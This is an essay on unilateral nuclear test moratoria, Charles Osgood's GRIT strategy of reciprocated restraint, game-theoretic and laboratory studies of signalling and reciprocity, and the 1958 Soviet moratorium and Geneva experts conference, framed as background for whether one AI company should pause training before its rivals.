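# Unilateral Nuclear Test Moratoria as Invitations to Reciprocity, and What They Suggest for One AI Lab's Pause

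## Nuclear testing, moratoria and Osgood's theory of reciprocated restraint

A nuclear test moratorium is a declared halt to test explosions that no treaty requires and that the declaring state can end. In 1958, 1963, 1985 and the early 1990s, a nuclear power stopped some or all of its tests before its rivals had agreed to stop theirs, hoping they would follow. Each halt was a unilateral initiative, a step of restraint that one side takes before any agreement, whether or not the other side responds. Between 1959 and 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood developed a theory of when such steps should work. The question has since come up among people concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence, who disagree over whether one company should pause the training of more capable models before its competitors do.

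### What test explosions are for, and who can detect them

States have tested nuclear weapons chiefly to develop new ones. For most of the Cold War, designers could not confidently calculate how a new warhead would behave, especially a thermonuclear one, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion stage. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, American designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen. Engineers also test reliability, by firing a warhead of a type already in the arsenal, and safety, by setting off a warhead's chemical explosive at a single point to check that an accident would not produce a nuclear explosion. Other tests expose ships, electronics or bunkers to blast and radiation to measure the effects.

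A state that stops testing keeps every warhead it already has. It mainly gives up new designs, and it slowly loses some confidence in its existing ones. A state that has just finished a series of tests loses far less by stopping than one that is about to begin a series.

In the 1950s most tests took place in the open air. An atmospheric test is fairly simple to arrange, allows very large yields and lets engineers observe blast and heat directly, but wind carries its radioactive debris across borders. Fallout from the Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had declared. For an underground test, engineers seal the device in a deep shaft or tunnel so that the rock holds nearly all the radioactivity. Digging takes time and money, and very large yields are hard to contain, but designers can still learn most of what they need. Weapons development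 could therefore continue under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide, whether they take place in the atmosphere or underground. In September 1949 an American plane carrying paper filters picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb within days of the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. Seismographs can record underground tests from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake slides along a fault. Small tests are harder to identify. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock registers at about magnitude 4, a size that thousands of earthquakes reach every year, and a tester can muffle the signal further by firing inside a large cavity. Seismographs also can't detect preparations,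 so a state can keep strictly to a moratorium while it builds the devices for its next series.

### Moratorium, treaty and the security dilemma

A leader can declare a moratorium in a speech, whereas governments must negotiate and ratify a treaty. The treaty text usually fixes how much notice a party must give before leaving (three months, in the case of the Partial Test Ban Treaty) and often how the parties will check on one another. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, count speed and flexibility among the attractions of unilateral steps, and add that each state can fit its step to its own forces. The lack of a negotiated agreement also has drawbacks. The rival has promised nothing, and without agreed inspections it generally has to check compliance with its own satellites and sensors, although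 the initiating state can choose to demonstrate what it has done. A leader can also reverse the policy quickly, which may itself be destabilising.

North Korea is a recent example of such a reversal. Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear tests and longer-range missile launches in April 2018 and declared it over at the end of 2019, which he could do without breaking a treaty or giving notice. In *A Bold Peace Offensive to Engage North Korea*, Aum and Lopez (2020) attribute the change partly to American concessions that seemed inadequate to Pyongyang.

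Rivals seldom stop arming on their own because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. What one side does to make itself safer makes the other less safe, so both arm. A government that tests a warhead to make sure its deterrent works cannot prove to its rival that it only wants to deter. The rival tests in response, the first government takes this as evidence of hostility, and both end up worse off than if neither had started. Because no higher authority can enforce restraint, each has reason to fear being the only one to hold back.

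How far a moratorium can ease this rivalry depends on how much of the rivalry comes from fear. A convincing gesture might be enough if both governments would stop once they trusted each other, but if one of them wants superiority for its own sake, the gesture gives it a lead. Many states are probably both frightened and ambitious, and reassurance can only reduce the fear.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

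Osgood, who taught psychology and communications at the University of Illinois, first published on the subject in a journal article, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959). The strategy's name appears in the title of his paper *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and he published a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, in 1962. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), Osgood recalled that he was doodling at a conference when he noticed that the initials of the strategy's name spelled GRIT.

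Osgood started from the fact that no one had negotiated the arms race; each side had acted on its own, and the other had responded. In a talk to a Harvard disarmament group, covered in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he found this hopeful, because powers that copied each other's belligerent moves so promptly might also copy peaceful ones. He defined a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a pattern for an equivalent step. His examples included the withdrawal of some foreign bases and a two-way early warning system, which would show that its owner did not intend to strike first.

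Osgood argued that people in a conflict sort the world into a good "we" and a bad "they", excuse in themselves what they condemn in the enemy, and fall back on habit as stress rises. He noted that many Americans in the 1960s could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had really fallen out, and suspected a communist trick. Someone who thinks this way will discount a friendly speech and probably a single friendly act, but a long series of consistently friendly acts is harder to dismiss. Much of the evidence he cited came from studies of how individuals process words and how groups decide under stress, so applying it to governments was a considerable leap.

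Washington and Moscow had been making conciliatory gestures for several years. According to the abstract of *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), which presents the GRIT argument, these gestures had mostly failed. The two governments did not grade them or sustain them as part of a consistent policy, used them as ammunition in the cold war, gave no public notice, and did not specify how the other side might reciprocate. GRIT is largely a list of corrections to those faults.

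### The rules and the reasons for them

An essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces six of the rules in the words of the 1962 book. Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, notes that Osgood's 1980 criteria gave much more weight than the earlier rules did to protecting the initiator in case the rival defects. In 1983 Osgood restated the scheme as ten rules, with a reason for each.

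Osgood held that no step should reduce a state's capacity to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage, and that conventional forces should stay at rough parity wherever the two sides confront each other. He saw the nuclear arsenal as a secure base from which a government could take limited risks, but wanted it kept to the minimum that deterrence needed. A test moratorium meets the requirement to preserve retaliatory capacity more easily than most forms of disarmament because it removes no warheads.

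Osgood advised announcing each step in advance, as part of a stated policy of reducing tension. Even a friendly surprise can be dangerous, and the stated policy helps the rival interpret the act. He warned against opening with something large and sudden, which the rival might take for a loss of nerve and exploit. The 1962 version also required that the opponent be unable to predict the field, place or time of the step before the announcement, presumably to keep the opponent from discounting it beforehand. Bidgood and Revill now recommend that the initiator speak privately to the rival before going public, to lower the risk that the rival dismisses the initiative as propaganda.

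In Osgood's theory, the initiator invites a response without demanding one. An open invitation puts the pressure of world opinion on the opponent and makes clear that the process can grow only if the opponent responds. A demand for an exact equivalent carries an implied threat. It also spoils the effect Osgood valued most, since he believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as voluntarily reciprocating. This approach is in slight tension with the 1961 complaint that earlier gestures had failed to spell out possible forms of reply, but the two are compatible if the initiator suggests several acceptable responses and insists on none of them.

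A government should carry out its announced step on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised to reciprocate. If it waits for a commitment, it is bargaining again. To protect itself, it should announce only steps it has already judged safe to take alone.

The early steps should be easy to check and obvious in meaning, because hostile states are secretive and suspicious, and they misread deeds as well as words. Osgood hoped that a series of such steps would also gradually reduce resistance to inspection. A complete halt to testing meets these requirements well, at least for explosions large enough to distinguish from earthquakes.

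Osgood's strategy requires the initiator to persist for a time even if the other side does not respond. He compared the process to the steady pounding of a nail, with pressure building as one announced act follows another, and admitted that most military men could not stand this part. Under the 1962 wording, the initiator should continue even through tension-raising events elsewhere, but no length of time is specified. The strategy's defenders can therefore blame any failure on the initiator giving up too soon.

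Under Osgood's theory, a state should vary its steps in kind and in place. Repeated concessions in one field, such as missile submarines, would weaken the state in that field, and steady pressure in the same place also narrows the rival's choice of reply. Osgood included cultural, scientific, economic and legal initiatives as well as military ones. A test moratorium on its own breaks this rule because each extension repeats the same act.

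In Osgood's theory, the initiator enlarges its steps as the rival responds. If the rival reciprocates fairly, the initiator can reasonably take somewhat larger risks; otherwise, it continues with steps of about the same size. A moratorium fits this rule awkwardly too, because a state that has stopped all its tests at once has no larger step left to offer in that field.

### Between disarmament and strength

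GRIT differs from unilateral disarmament, though critics often confused the two. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished them in *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in 1965. Unilateral disarmers wanted one side to dismantle its military, or at least its nuclear arsenal, completely and quickly, whatever the opponent did, though they expected the opponent to follow. W. H. Ferry argued for that position in the same period in "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", an address that a Quaker organisation published as a pamphlet. Osgood's initiatives give up much less. A government can stop after any step, and it can still retaliate if an opponent takes advantage.

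The other alternative was to bargain from strength by building up, holding out, and conceding only in exchange for something. Osgood thought this led each side to do nothing while trying to force the other to move. He did not reject negotiation, and thought that initiatives might give it the momentum it lacked. The Clinton St. Quarterly essay quotes the 1962 book's description of GRIT as "more like courtship than marriage". But he insisted that a government could not combine GRIT with bargaining from strength. Threats and promises provoke incompatible reactions, he argued, and each destroys the other's credibility.

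Later admirers of Osgood's theory have not always kept conciliation separate from threats. Aum and Lopez recommend conciliatory steps towards North Korea together with explicit warnings of economic and military responses to further violations. They cite South Korea's 2017 approach, in which President Moon Jae-in offered talks and a halt to hostile acts while also supporting sanctions and holding joint missile tests with the United States. North Korea did respond in early 2018, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show whether the offers, the pressure or something else moved it.

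The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a similar strategy, which he called gradualism, in *The Hard Way to Peace* (1962). Arthur Waskow reviewed the book together with Osgood's in *Disarmament as a Special Case in Military Strategy*. Like Osgood, Etzioni began with limited gestures that required nothing in return, to open the way to communication and trust. Arms control would follow as an interim stage in which both sides could freeze their arsenals, and the eventual goal was to abolish the weapons. He described the approach as offering the most gain for the least regret. In a Harvard lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace* (1962), he also called for treating the cold war, the arms race and the conflicts underlying them together. Etzioni later saw the events of 1963 as a trial of these ideas.

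In a survey of the arms debate, the economist Robert Levine put Osgood, Etzioni and Waskow in one school, between those who wanted to disarm at once and the strategists of deterrence. In November 1963, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books protested that Levine had made the three sound as if they valued disarmament above political freedom, which they would have denied.

### The objection that a rival will pocket each concession

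Many of their contemporaries thought the scheme naive. They argued that a hostile power would accept each concession, give back nothing of substance and wait for the next. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Protracted Conflict*, from the same era, expresses the underlying view that communists were counting on the weariness of the democracies, and that any settlement would be a truce at best and at worst would sap the Western will to resist. The argument soon reached party politics. Time's *Throwing the Book* recounts that when Osgood contributed to *The Liberal Papers*, a collection that grew out of a Democratic congressional study group, the Republican Senate leader Everett Dirksen said the book deserved the title "Our American Munich", a reference to Britain's failed effort to avert war in the late 1930s. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, finds that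 politicians and commentators still rely on the image left by that failure, while the scholarship on appeasement has moved well away from it.

Time made a more precise criticism. It argued that Osgood accused American policymakers of seeing the cold war in black and white, but that he and his fellow contributors also oversimplified it by seeing two similar shades of grey. This criticism has some force. GRIT does not require the two sides to be morally alike, but it does require both to be arming partly out of fear.

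Osgood replied that every course in the nuclear age involves risk, including doing nothing, and that in GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". That is a good answer for any one step but a weaker one for a series, because he also wanted the initiator to continue at the same level of risk when no answer came, and ten small unanswered steps can add up to a large one. The obvious remedy is to choose steps that a government can reverse. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince. Those requirements are hard to meet together. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on three cases of American and Soviet restraint, conclude that a state seeking reciprocation should choose steps that are costly and difficult to reverse, because those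 show that it is sincere. But the state also loses more by taking such steps if its rival accepts the benefit and does nothing in return.

Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT guarantees that a rival who behaved well over small matters will do so over larger ones. Osgood intended larger steps as a reward for good conduct, but they also increase the temptation to cheat because the rival has more to gain.

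Horowitz sympathised with the strategy but thought its psychology was too optimistic. He argued that the cold war was a matter of "national interests, and not of wills", and that showing officials under stress a rational policy would not make them rational. He added that arms workers in the initiating country depended on the contest for their living, so a policy meant to calm the enemy could frighten them. His objection is harder to answer than Dirksen's because it applies even when the rival is sincere.

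None of this shows that rivals always take concessions without reciprocating. But for months, a rival that won't reciprocate looks the same as one that is slow to do so. After Moon's overture in July 2017, North Korea carried out a nuclear test and two more intercontinental missile tests before it changed course.

### Five questions for each case

The theory and the objections to it suggest five things to ask whenever a state, or a company, holds back first.

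1. What did the restraint cost? A costly signal is an act that shows intentions because a party with other intentions would not find it worth the price. A halt declared just after a full series of tests is a poor one, and the rival will usually know it.
2. Could the rival see it? Here the means of checking matter, and so does what they miss, such as preparations to start again.
3. Did the initiator clearly invite a response? The rival needs to know that an answer is welcome and roughly what would count as one. A demand for an exact match is a different act, and so is a statement aimed mainly at the initiator's own public.
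4. Where was the rival in its own weapons programme? A state halfway through developing a new warhead gives up far more by stopping than one that has finished. Bidgood and Revill advise acting when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation.
5. What did the rival do that it would not have done anyway? Reciprocation means a comparable step that the rival takes at least partly because of the first side's step. If the rival had already planned a pause, or had run out of things to test, its halt is a coincidence, however warmly both governments describe it. This is the hardest of the five to answer, because it calls for evidence of what the rival intended beforehand.

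## Game models and laboratory experiments on restraint

Osgood's critics and defenders disagreed mainly about what the other side wanted. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express that disagreement in numbers. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each values mutual restraint at 4, mutual racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Which game they are in depends on how much each values racing while the other holds back.

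| A government's choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

### Fear, temptation and deadlock

In an assurance game, a government prefers joint restraint, worth 4, to racing while its rival restrains, worth 3. It may still race because it fears that the rival will. If both race, each gets 2, and a government that restrains alone gets 0. If a government puts the probability that its rival will restrain at p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3. Two governments that each put the probability at one half will both race, although both would prefer joint restraint. A moratorium that raised the rival's estimate from one half to three quarters would make restraint the rival's best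 choice, even if its preferences stayed the same.

The threshold depends on how bad it is to restrain alone. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, p would have to reach 6/7. Osgood's insistence on keeping the capacity to retaliate makes sense here, because a government that can survive misjudging its rival needs less trust to hold back.

In a prisoner's dilemma where the rival restrains with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from restraint. Even a government certain that its rival will restrain does better by racing, with 5 instead of 4. Trust therefore doesn't make restraint the better choice in a single round, and a government that restrains first only gives its rival the chance to get 5.

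A government may also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, perhaps because its armed services want the new weapons or because it expects to win. Game theorists call this deadlock. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found an example in the 1955 disarmament talks. By May the Americans and Soviets had nearly agreed on the main terms of a treaty, but no treaty followed. Evangelista concluded from declassified documents that Washington did not want an agreement at the time. He thinks the case counts against GRIT because Osgood believed the obstacle was in the minds of individual leaders, while much of it in this case was domestic pressure for arms.

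Two governments in any of these games can look much the same from outside, since both arm and both say they would stop if the other did.

### Repetition, and leaving a race that has already begun

Rivals rarely face each other only once. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that the rival holds back until the other side races, then races forever. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a government that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it when 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or when δ is at least 1/3.

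People cooperate more when another round is more likely. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with computer opponents, people cooperated in 9.5 per cent of first rounds when the chance of another round was 0.1, and in 76 per cent when it was 0.7. The effect is much weaker in similar experiments where people play one another, presumably because they are unsure what the other person will do.

Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, a review of the field, recount how the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for the best strategy in the repeated game. In 1980 he invited scholars to submit strategies and played them against one another by computer. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fifteen, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The top eight strategies were all "nice", meaning that they did not defect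 first, at least until the last few moves. Axelrod circulated these results and held a second tournament with 62 entrants, which tit-for-tat also won. A more patient rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, against a different set of opponents. The right amount of patience therefore depends on the opponent, which complicates Osgood's advice to persist for a time without an answer.

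Governments sometimes misread each other's actions, which never happened to the programs in Axelrod's tournaments. If two players follow tit-for-tat, one mistaken report of cheating can lead them to retaliate against each other indefinitely. Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane thought that détente, the easing of Soviet–American relations in the 1970s, collapsed partly in this way, with each side convinced that the other was exploiting its restraint. In later simulations, Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod made one move in a hundred go wrong. A generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, did best in the tournament. When errors were more frequent, a "contrite" version did better. Under this version, a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating.

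The conditions that matter in these models also appear in diplomatic history. McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) studies three American attempts at nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union. It concludes that cooperation lasts longer when leaders look far ahead, see no relative advantage at stake and would find it hard to conceal cheating. In the game's terms, δ is high, the temptation to race alone is low and there is little noise. Three cases alone are too few to establish McDonnell's conclusion.

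Tit-for-tat works best from a fresh start, because two governments that are already racing and copy each other will go on racing. Osgood designed GRIT for rivals in that position, so it requires one of them to show restraint while the other is still racing.

A government that restrains itself first gets 0 instead of 2 in that round. If the rival plays tit-for-tat, it restrains itself in the next round, and from then on both get 4 instead of 2. If the rival does nothing, the initiator goes back to racing, and its total loss is 2. With a 90 per cent chance of each further round, the initiator can expect nine later rounds, so it can expect to gain 18 from a responsive rival. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is responsive exceeds one in nine. This threshold is the same in both games because the value of racing alone doesn't enter the calculation, although a rival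 in an assurance game is more likely to respond.

Those odds are favourable, but they depend heavily on the rival responding quickly. If the initiator must hold back for five rounds before even a responsive rival reciprocates, the expected loss rises to about 8.2 and the expected gain falls to about 11.8. The initiator then needs to be nearly 70 per cent sure that the rival is responsive. These figures also hold only if the initiator can recover after falling behind. If a few rounds of racing alone would give the rival a permanent lead, the loss is much larger.

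Osgood's small steps are one way to lower the stake. A step a tenth of the size risks a tenth as much, and if it reveals whether the rival responds, larger steps can follow. But a very small step may reveal nothing, because a government with no intention of restraining itself could also take it at little risk.

### Gestures that only a trustworthy side would make

In a 2000 article and a 2005 book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large a reassuring gesture has to be. Suppose the rival does not know whether the initiator is trustworthy (with assurance game payoffs) or an exploiter (with prisoner's dilemma payoffs). If the rival believes the gesture, it will restrain. A trustworthy initiator then gains 2 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. An exploiter gains 3, because racing while the rival restrains gives it 5 instead of 2.

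The gesture therefore separates the two types only if a trustworthy side loses less than 2 by making it and an exploiter loses more than 3. The loss must be greater for a side that means to race, so raising it equally for both doesn't work. If both lose 1, both will make the gesture and the rival learns nothing. If both lose 4, neither will make it. If both lose 2.5, only the exploiter will, which is worse than useless.

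For a nuclear state, that suggests giving up something it would need for an attack or a lead, but not if it only wanted to deter. One example would be stopping tests just before the last trials of a new first-strike warhead.

Kydd's own model has two rounds, and an exploiter and a trustworthy side differ in what they give up by showing restraint in the first. If the rival also holds back, an exploiter loses 1 by restraining itself (it gets 4 instead of 5), while a trustworthy side gains 1 (4 instead of 3). If the rival races, both lose 2 by restraining themselves. The model therefore applies most directly when the two sides move at the same time and each might hold back. Against a rival that is certain to keep racing, an initiator needs a step that hurts an exploiter more than a trustworthy side for some other reason, such as the weapons it gives up.

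Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find first-round stakes of the right size, however little they trust each other at the start. The stakes must be high enough that an exploiter would rather cheat at once, and low enough that a trustworthy state will take the risk. This contradicts offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They argue that gestures are nearly always either too small to be convincing or too dangerous to make.

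In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired players at random and gave each one either trustworthy or exploiting payoffs. Players knew their own type, but only the probability (one third, one half or two thirds) that the other was trustworthy. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. After the first round, each player saw what the other had done and guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if correct. The players then played the second round for up to a dollar.

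The mechanism worked as Kydd described. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also trusted cooperation more when it had cost more. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

However, the players cooperated much less than the theory implies, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. In theory, two trustworthy players should have cooperated in the second round every time in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and prior trust. Prior trust also mattered, contrary to Kydd's claim. When players began with a one-in-three chance that the other was trustworthy, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This is discouraging because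 gestures seem to work least well between bitter rivals, who need them most.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists had begun testing restraint on students long before Kydd. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit-for-tat to Axelrod's tournament, and Albert Chammah had each of 70 pairs of students play the prisoner's dilemma 300 times. Cooperation usually fell at first and then recovered as players escaped mutual defection, so some rivals can evidently return to cooperation without a planned initiative.

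Most tests of a particular strategy paired a student with a simulated opponent that followed a script. Players mostly exploited an opponent that always cooperated, except in games whose payoffs already inclined them to start by cooperating. This is roughly what one would expect from the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

The psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal in *Inducing Trust* (1968). Pilisuk and Rapoport had earlier developed an arms-race version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players could disarm gradually by converting missiles to peaceful use. Pilisuk and Skolnick compared a simulated opponent who matched the student's last move with one who went slightly further each time. In some versions, the players could also announce their intentions beforehand. Conciliatory moves combined with honest announcements worked best,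 as Osgood would have predicted. Pilisuk's later version, in *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984), let players request an inspection of the other's weapons, refuse one, or launch a surprise attack. These additions make the game more like a real arms race, where refusing an inspection also gives the other side evidence.

A 1971 experiment by Wilson, which Crescenzi and colleagues describe, gives less support for patience. Wilson suspected that strict tit-for-tat would trap players in mutual defection, so he also tested two conciliatory versions that never retaliated more than two or three times in a row, and a harsher one that punished each defection twice. Teams of male students cooperated most with plain tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more with the harsher version than with either conciliatory one. However, Wilson's opponents did not explain their moves, and explanation is a large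 part of GRIT.

Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran the most sustained series of GRIT experiments and in 1978 published a broadly favourable review of the laboratory evidence for Osgood's rules. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four simulated opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. Of the other three, one played competitively and used announcements to deceive, one played tit-for-tat in silence, and one cooperated half the time.

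Both groups and individuals cooperated most with the GRIT opponent. The result for groups is useful because governments decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. But the tit-for-tat opponent made no announcements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GRIT's moves from that of its words. GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents were cooperating consistently without announcements. GRIT appears to have brought about cooperation sooner, but there is no sign that it made cooperation more durable.

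Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, tested how the wording of a conciliatory message affects cooperation. They had 48 students play against an opponent who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round ten, some students received a note that said in effect "If you cooperate, I will". Others received an outright promise of cooperation and were told that this was how both players would earn the most points. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the outright promise increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the students could have exploited the opponent most easily.

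This supports Osgood's view that an initiator should invite a response without making its own step conditional. The support is modest because only about 16 students received each treatment. The outright promise also included an argument about shared interest that the conditional one lacked, which may explain part of the difference.

In another experiment, 96 students chose before, after or at the same time as the simulated player. The results supported the prediction that GRIT would draw more cooperation than a half-cooperative opponent in all three sequences, even when the student could see the opponent's move and take advantage of it. Retaliation also seems to matter. When an opponent first began to promise cooperation, students cooperated more if it had previously answered their penalties with equal ones. The effect wore off, probably because the opponent then let them exploit its promises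 without punishment.

Patchen's *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between states. He found that both supported a policy of general reciprocity, with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. This amounts to tit-for-tat with a GRIT opening, and is probably the fairest reading of the laboratory evidence.

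These experiments have an advantage over any historical case because the experimenters assigned students to opponents at random and therefore knew roughly what the students would have done without the initiative. Nobody knows what Khrushchev or Reagan would have done without one. The experiments show that a stranger's announced restraint can cause people to cooperate when everything else stays the same.

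Governments differ from the students in ways that probably make restraint harder. A student who misjudged the opponent lost only a few points or cents. The students could read the payoffs on a sheet, whereas a government has to guess what its rival wants. The scripted GRIT opponent did what it announced, and no one in the experiments could secretly prepare to resume racing. A group of students also shares one score, while a weapons laboratory and a foreign ministry in the same country may want opposite things, a difficulty Evangelista identified in the events of 1955. But governments have more time to think, and leaders who fear nuclear war have a stronger reason to cooperate than students playing for small change.

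### Counting what the superpowers did

Statisticians have looked for reciprocity in the behaviour of states themselves, mostly using event data. Coders produce these data by reading news reports and classifying each public act of one state towards another, from military attacks to friendly agreements. Researchers then weight the acts and combine them into a score for cooperation or hostility over each period.

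*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990), the best-known study of this kind, used three event data sets to follow the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. Earlier researchers had mostly examined only the two superpowers. The study analysed six series, one for each country's behaviour towards each of the others, using vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all six. If American behaviour towards the Soviet Union improves the prediction of what the Soviet Union does next, after allowing for its own recent behaviour, that counts as evidence of a Soviet response.

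Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all tended to answer in kind and to repeat what they had been doing. *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991) describes great-power behaviour as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, the United States reciprocated more than the Soviet Union overall, but it became less consistent over the years while the Soviet Union became more consistent. None of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment, which is evidence against the theory that pressure produces concessions. Nor did they systematically answer cooperation with hostility. That result doesn't rule out the critics' main fear, that a rival will simply accept a concession and do nothing, because doing nothing would not show up as hostility.

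Goldstein and Freeman concluded that relations had improved two steps forward and one step back, and that cooperative initiatives combined with reciprocity could improve them further. They also examined six initiatives individually, including Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium.

Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, also writing in 1990, instead found no short-term reciprocity among the same three powers. In their analysis, each state mostly continued its own past behaviour, and relations drifted back towards a long-run level after a crisis. If they are right, the effect of a single gesture would usually fade, and only a sustained change of policy would move the relationship. This is closer to Osgood's emphasis on persistence than to tit-for-tat.

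Findings on reciprocity also depend on the kind of behaviour studied. Most of the great-power studies that Crescenzi and colleagues list as finding no reciprocity dealt with military spending or arms races, while the findings of reciprocity come largely from broader measures of diplomatic and military behaviour. Weapons programmes take years and have their own budgets and constituencies, so a government may respond to a friendly speech within weeks without delaying its next warhead. Evidence that Moscow and Washington reciprocated in general is therefore weak evidence about whether one of them would stop testing because the other had.

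In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), Goldstein used evidence on American and Chinese behaviour to build a formal model. He found that in most situations resembling a prisoner's dilemma, partly matching the other side's move was nearly as effective as fully matching it, because great powers expect to deal with each other for a long time. An initiator may therefore not need to wait for an exact match.

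Reciprocity does not always improve relations, because states can also reciprocate hostility. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) examined 12 pairs of states or other parties and found reciprocity in nearly all of those in sustained conflict. Reciprocity did not predict whether a pair would become more cooperative over the long term. The paper concluded that cooperation needed either reciprocity between the two parties or responsiveness to American actions, but that even both together did not guarantee it.

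Event data are less useful for studying moratoria because they record acts, and a moratorium consists mostly of tests that do not take place. A halt of a year and a half appears as an announcement, a few extensions and the rival's statements about them. If the rival also stops, the data can show that its halt came later, but not whether it had planned to stop anyway. Historians need test schedules and the minutes of leaders' meetings to determine that.

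## The 1958–1961 test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union's legislature, the Supreme Soviet, decreed that the country would stop all nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The decree left the Soviet Union free to resume if the other two kept testing. Soviet engineers had just finished a run of tests, having fired about fifteen devices since the start of the year, while the Americans were about to begin Hardtack, a long-announced series in the Pacific.

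Moscow had a receptive audience because fear of fallout had grown with the number of atmospheric tests. Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), count 231 such tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), Khrushchev cited an appeal against testing by 9,235 academics in 44 countries and argued that three powers could agree on a halt more easily than a larger number could later.

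A few days before the Soviet announcement, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested that President Eisenhower act first by declaring that the United States intended no more tests for two years after Hardtack. Dulles expected Khrushchev to act within days, and he thought good world opinion vital to the American cause in the long run. In *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, he recorded strong opposition from Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency that built the weapons), and from the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the allies might conclude that America had become frightened. Dulles dropped the idea.

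Eisenhower replied irritably in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958). He found it peculiar that a government that had just held tests "of unprecedented intensity" should prominently renounce testing while quietly reserving the right to resume. But he also proposed that technical experts from both sides start work at once on how to police a halt. The American Hardtack test series went ahead from late April, with 35 shots.

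### The Geneva experts and the autumn rush

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from eight countries compared ways of detecting explosions through airborne debris, sound waves, radio signals and ground tremors. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They also discussed a network of 650 stations that could detect underground tests down to one kiloton. The final report did not settle who would staff the posts, or how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

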